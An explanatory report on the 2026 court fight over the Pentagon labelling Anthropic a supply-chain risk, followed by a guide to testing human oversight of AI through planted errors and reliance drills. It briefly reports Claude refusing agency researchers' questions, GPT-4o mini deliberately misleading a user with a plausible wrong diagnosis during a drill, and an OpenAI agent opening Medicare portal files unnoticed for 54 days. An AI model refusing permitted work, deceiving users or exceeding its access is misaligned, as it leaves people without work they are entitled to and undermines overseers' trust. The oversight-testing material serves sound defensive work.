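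Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events described in a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

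The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

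#### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations their forces carry out. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives.

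Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, extended the argument to contractors. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications", work that many defence suppliers do. That is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. He may have had other terms in mind or overstated the restrictions.

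Anthropic's position was partly about reliability. According to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the order reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company thought Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and its developer may know its faults better than the customer does.

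Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the company's legal challenge. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers can't keep safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They also argued that the government announced its decision first and supplied the reasons later.

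The Pentagon seems right that a supplier should not have the final say over military policy. But it could have rejected Anthropic's conditions by buying from other companies, as it does on GenAI.mil. The designation went much further than that. Congress could settle the underlying question better than either side by setting limits that bind the department whichever model it buys.

#### Two laws and two rulings

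The government designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against it in August. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand.

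The federal appeals court in Washington handled the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

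The judges disagreed at a hearing in May. Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting.

The two rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Steptoe explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, and that the appeals court did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no such motive, while Henderson thought it did. The appeals court also rejected the free-speech retaliation argument that Judge Lin had accepted.

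The ruling could affect other suppliers too. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. All language model developers train their models, and most can update them. Suppliers also use updates to repair faults, such as a model omitting hospital letters. The court also relied on Claude's refusals and Anthropic's objections, so a company that accepts all lawful uses is probably at much less risk.

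On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation remains in force.

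The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. Michael gave a narrower answer in November, saying the department was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the things Anthropic refuses to do.

#### What Anthropic could see

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab. He added that such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

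If Anthropic couldn't tell whether its model had contributed to one of the most closely examined strikes of the war, it probably couldn't check whether the department was obeying its prohibitions either, and would have had to rely on the customer, a whistleblower or the press. The evidence here is one statement by a chief executive with good reason to be careful, and the company may have known more about other uses. Anthropic can study patterns of use on its commercial services, but a supplier may not be able to see that information on classified networks.

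His remark about red lines shows how little the two prohibitions covered. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply when a model summarises intelligence and an officer approves the target. Full compliance with Anthropic's terms would not have corrected the school's reportedly outdated entry in the targeting database.

A contract could give the supplier some of the missing information by requiring the department to report any serious incident involving the model, with the classified details removed. The EU AI Act puts a similar duty on deployers, but not for purely military systems.

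## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

A contract can require the Pentagon to report serious incidents involving a supplier's model, but nobody can report an error that every reviewer missed. An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by including known errors in the material they review. It can also time their reviews, check whether their corrections were right, and rehearse switching the system off.

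### What to measure

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: handover, error detection and synergy. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails, so the organisation should measure how long that takes. For error detection, it should measure the share of errors people catch. To claim synergy, it has to compare people using AI with people alone and with AI alone.

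A detection rate covers only the outputs people review. If reviewers catch 55% of the errors they see but read only one summary in ten, they catch 5.5% of all errors. The share people review can be much smaller with agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people review about 50 of them.

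The time spent on each review can show that oversight is bad, but not that it is good. An official who approves a summary of a 140-page file after 40 seconds has not read the file. Even a 40-minute review may be inadequate, because the official could have been distracted for half of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complicated. Falling times could also mean that staff have got better at the job.

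The time from a fault to an intervention includes several delays. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had opened files on the Medicare portal, and about four more weeks to tell the government. A benefits agency could test its own response by having someone report a pretend fault on a Saturday night, then recording when a person reads the report, when it reaches someone who can suspend the tool, and when the tool stops.

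The agency should also ask whether anyone has stopped the system outside a rehearsal. If nobody has in two years, there may have been no need, or staff may be afraid to stop it. A rehearsal can confirm that the switch works, but not that an official would use it while 3,000 claims were waiting.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Spanish police use VioGén, a non-generative algorithm, to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the Durham tool, this could mean that officers trusted the algorithm blindly or that it was usually right.

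Two offices can have the same override rate even if one removes errors and the other adds them. Suppose each reviews 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are wrong, and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. The first office corrects all 20 wrong summaries, while the second corrects two and spoils 18 sound ones. The second office ends up with 36 wrong summaries, 16 more than if nobody had reviewed them.

To tell the offices apart, someone has to compare samples of both the overridden and the accepted summaries with the original files. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, recommends logging what reviewers decided and what they considered. Such a log also has legal value. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate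 a genuine assessment, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

### Threat images at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, tests its staff with planted threats during ordinary work. Software adds fictional guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and officers are expected to spot them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Managers check the scores every month, and officers who fall below a secret target must take remedial training.

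The planted images also keep officers alert and give them practice with items they seldom see. The EDPS recommends the method as a model for overseeing automated decisions, partly because officers learn at once whether they caught the item.

TSA doesn't rely on this test alone, because spotting a gun on a screen is only part of the job. GAO reported about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. An agency could similarly check whether a reviewer who notices an error in a benefits summary can get the payment corrected.

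TSA policy required airports to send all their threat-image results to the national database. GAO found that airports had not sent them all, because some software was incompatible and uploads were not automatic. The missing data limited TSA's ability to use the results to improve training.

Generated text is harder to test in this way because its errors include omissions. Adding an invented operation to a medical summary is much like adding a gun to an X-ray image. To create an omission, the tester has to remove something from the summary, such as any mention of the hospital letter, and the reviewer can find the gap only by opening the file.

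### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into a system's output and records whether the user rejects them. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk of doing so. It then runs the drill, checks whether anyone came to harm, and helps users who relied too heavily on the system. Staff can write the mistakes by hand or instruct the model to produce them. In one example, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, named the wrong heart condition and gave a plausible reason for it after being instructed to mislead the user.

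Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. A drill alone can't establish over-reliance, because the organisation also needs to know how its staff perform without the AI.

They also outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone, a second would have AI assistance, and a third would have the same assistance plus one or two planted errors and immediate feedback on whether they had caught them. The drill would have worked if the third group relied less on bad advice without doing worse overall.

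No published trial seems to have tested a full reliance drill in a working office since then. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance to match the accuracy of the advice within a few rounds, but notes that such prompt feedback may be rare in realistic settings. A drill could provide some of that feedback.

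Other recent work consists mainly of proposals. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss, and the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in intelligence work based on public material, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in that field. It found only one directly relevant study, in which ten experts judged fake reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as real ones.

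### A test with 60 planted errors

A benefits agency that wants to plant 60 errors in its summaries should first check that the errors are fair. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in research designs, offers a good method. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. Caseworkers could do the same with summaries, and the agency could drop any error they considered trivial.

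The agency also needs to include sound summaries in the test, or a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used 120 artificial sets of audit documents to test automated monitoring. Twenty were sound and 100 contained one error each. An answer key recorded the type of each error and the documents it affected. The same design would work for human reviewers.

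If the reviewers catch 33 of the 60 planted errors, their detection rate is 55%. With only 60 errors, chance could have shifted that figure considerably. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or about 42% to 68%. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side, the agency would need about 380 planted errors.

If 2% of real summaries are wrong, 20 in every 1,000 contain an error. Reviewers who catch 55% of them let 9 through. The interval around that 55% gives a range of about 6 to 12 missed errors.

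The average detection rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the planted errors were 30 invented facts and 30 omissions, and the reviewers caught 27 of the invented facts but only 6 of the omissions. If four-fifths of the errors in real summaries are omissions, the reviewers would catch about 34% of real errors, and about 13 faulty summaries in 1,000 would get through. The agency should therefore report the detection rate for each type of error separately and plant errors in roughly the proportions that occur in real work.

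#### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer also catches 55% of errors, and the two reviewers miss errors independently of each other, 45% of the remaining 9 errors would get past both, leaving about 4 errors in every 1,000 summaries. The actual number would probably be higher, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch.

Suppose the 20 faulty summaries include 10 with invented facts and 10 with omissions, and both reviewers catch 90% of the invented facts and 20% of the omissions. The first reviewer misses 1 invented fact and 8 omissions. The second will probably catch the remaining invented fact but miss about 6 of the 8 omissions. Between 6 and 7 faulty summaries get through instead of 4, even though the reviewers never influenced each other.

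AI reviewers have shown the same pattern. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

A second reviewer helps more if they work differently from the first, for example by listing the important facts from the file before opening the summary. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which reviewers check each other's decisions, from parallel review, in which they judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review avoids the risk that the second person simply trusts the first, but both people have to do the full review.

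### Twelve assumptions

Planted errors mainly test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but oversight can fail for other reasons. The EDPS lists twelve common but often mistaken assumptions about overseeing automated decision-making in general. The tests in this table are suggestions for a benefits agency, not part of the EDPS's guidance.

| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Give it unusual files, such as handwritten letters |
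| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Count how many of those files reach a caseworker |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | Compare decisions on the same files with and without summaries |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Ask reviewers to show how they assessed a file |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Find out what happened to people who overrode the tool |
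| People and machines work better together | Compare them with each working alone |
| Reviewers have a working way to override | Correct a test summary and see whether the payment changes |
| Explanations improve oversight | Plant the same errors with and without explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Calculate how many errors still get through |
| Reviewers know what to do | Stage a fault and see whom they tell |
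| Reviewers are able to do the task | Plant errors at the end of a long shift |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Check whether their targets reward speed |

One of the EDPS's examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments but was not a modern language model. Its recommendations were sometimes unsafe, and its providers assumed that doctors would catch the mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. A test with planted errors could have shown that this assumption was wrong before anyone used the system on patients.

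### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is among the best supported remedies for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced the problem. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer's first answer creates a record for auditors. Deciding first takes a lot of time, but an agency could require it for a random tenth of files. If reading the file takes 45 minutes and an ordinary check takes 5, the average review would then take 9 minutes.

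The evidence supports using source links only where checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations on antidepressants reduced accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. Source links make checking easier, but they can't reveal what an answer omits.

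Making people pause to answer a question has mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's plans and drafts contained errors. Those who had to consider the plan's assumptions were the most accurate, while those given "what if" prompts were less accurate than those given no prompts. Most of the differences in over-reliance between groups could have been due to chance. An agency should therefore test the exact question it plans to use. A countdown that only delays approval is even less certain to help.

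Warnings are cheaper but may not work in every setting. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice in experiments set in a medical context. A warning made little difference in the European Commission's experiment with human resources and banking professionals, perhaps because the participants were also considering their employers' interests.

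Workload caps are based more on arithmetic than on trials. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, a reviewer can complete ten in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and no training will raise that to forty. Software can enforce the cap by blocking access to an eleventh file. It is less clear how many files a reviewer can check before their attention declines, but the agency could estimate this by planting errors at different times of day.

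Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, to prevent fatigue. The EDPS cites a proposal for term limits on oversight roles, so that overseers don't grow too close to the organisation they supervise. Neither source reports a trial of rotation for these purposes. Moving people too often could waste the domain knowledge that has most consistently helped reviewers in experiments.

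Doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths unaided after their hospitals introduced a detection tool, which indirectly supports regular practice without AI. Nobody has shown how much practice would prevent such a decline. One morning a week takes a tenth of a person's working time, but it also lets the agency measure unaided performance, which it needs to do to recognise over-reliance. Training can also include examples of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to such failures reduced automation bias.

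Cases such as the Polish job centres, where managers discouraged overrides, support protecting people who refuse. The EDPS gives another example: in 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades, and its external advisory group had no power to change it. A written promise not to punish overrides is a start, but an agency should also check the appraisals of people who overrode the tool, especially those who turned out to be wrong. If one manager's team never overrides the tool and similar teams do, the agency should find out why.

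### Costs, gaming and live operations

Hunter and colleagues give an example in which an error is planted in one of every thousand emails that a system drafts for doctors. At that rate, an office that produces 500 summaries a week would need 120 weeks to plant 60 errors. If it planted an error in one of every 50 summaries, it would need only six weeks. But if 2% of summaries are already wrong, reviewers would then see about twice as many errors as usual. This might make them more alert, which would be good for claimants but would make the measured detection rate higher than the rate in an ordinary week.

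They might also stop using a good tool. In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate of a diagram generator and found that people used it less after seeing more errors (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill, partly to prevent this.

People can also game the test. Colleagues may warn each other about a planted file, and a manager who wants a good score may plant errors that are easy to find. If pay depends on the detection rate, reviewers have a reason to flag anything doubtful, so the agency has to count false alarms too. Hunter and colleagues point out that some staff may switch to outside AI tools to avoid the drills.

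These measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. Staff who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious. An agency could tell each reviewer their own score privately and give managers only the team's results, though it would still need a way to deal with someone who repeatedly approves dangerous errors.

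The most serious risk is that a planted error causes real harm. In the example with doctors' emails, the software would stop doctors from sending any email during the drill. A benefits agency would need a similar block on payments, and would have to remove the false summary from anywhere staff might have copied it. Using copies of closed cases is safer, but staff may realise it is a test and check more carefully than usual.

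Hunter and colleagues consider live drills in nuclear command too dangerous under any circumstances. They also rule them out for military threat analysis, where they propose long exercises in a separate training environment instead. An exercise based on the warehouse could leave the informant's report out of the summary and record whether anyone opens the original reports before approving a simulated strike.

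### What should happen after a failed test?

An agency should decide what counts as failure before it sees the result. Suppose it sets a limit of 5 faulty summaries getting through in every 1,000. The reviewers in the example let through 9, and even the favourable end of the interval is about 6, so they clearly fail. To meet the limit, the agency would have to raise their detection rate to 75% or reduce the tool's error rate from 2% to about 1.1%.

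Organisations often respond to poor test results by retraining staff. After government inspectors ran covert tests at checkpoints in 2015, TSA put nearly all its screeners through an eight-hour course, according to GAO. At the time, TSA did not evaluate whether its training improved the agency's results. Retraining makes sense if one reviewer does much worse than the others. If most reviewers miss the same omissions, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or the tool.

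Any redesign should therefore address the type of error that reviewers missed. For omissions, the agency could show reviewers a list of every document in the file and mark those the summary doesn't mention. It would then repeat the test with new errors. It would need about 160 errors in the test before the change and 160 in the test after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 55% to 70% in the share of errors caught.

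If that isn't enough, the agency can narrow the tool's use. Officials could use summaries to find documents but not to decide claims, or use them only for files short enough to read in full. A headquarters could keep a ranking tool for planning drone flights but stop using it to nominate targets.

Withdrawing a tool is appropriate when it regularly makes dangerous mistakes that staff don't catch. Hunter and colleagues describe this step as extreme but possibly justified. The agency should set a deadline for the decision, because known weaknesses can otherwise remain for years. In a later review of TSA's covert tests, GAO recommended time frames and milestones for the main steps in fixing the problems the tests revealed. The benefits agency could give itself three months to pass a second test and suspend the tool if it fails. It can suspend the tool only if enough of its staff can still work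 from the original files.
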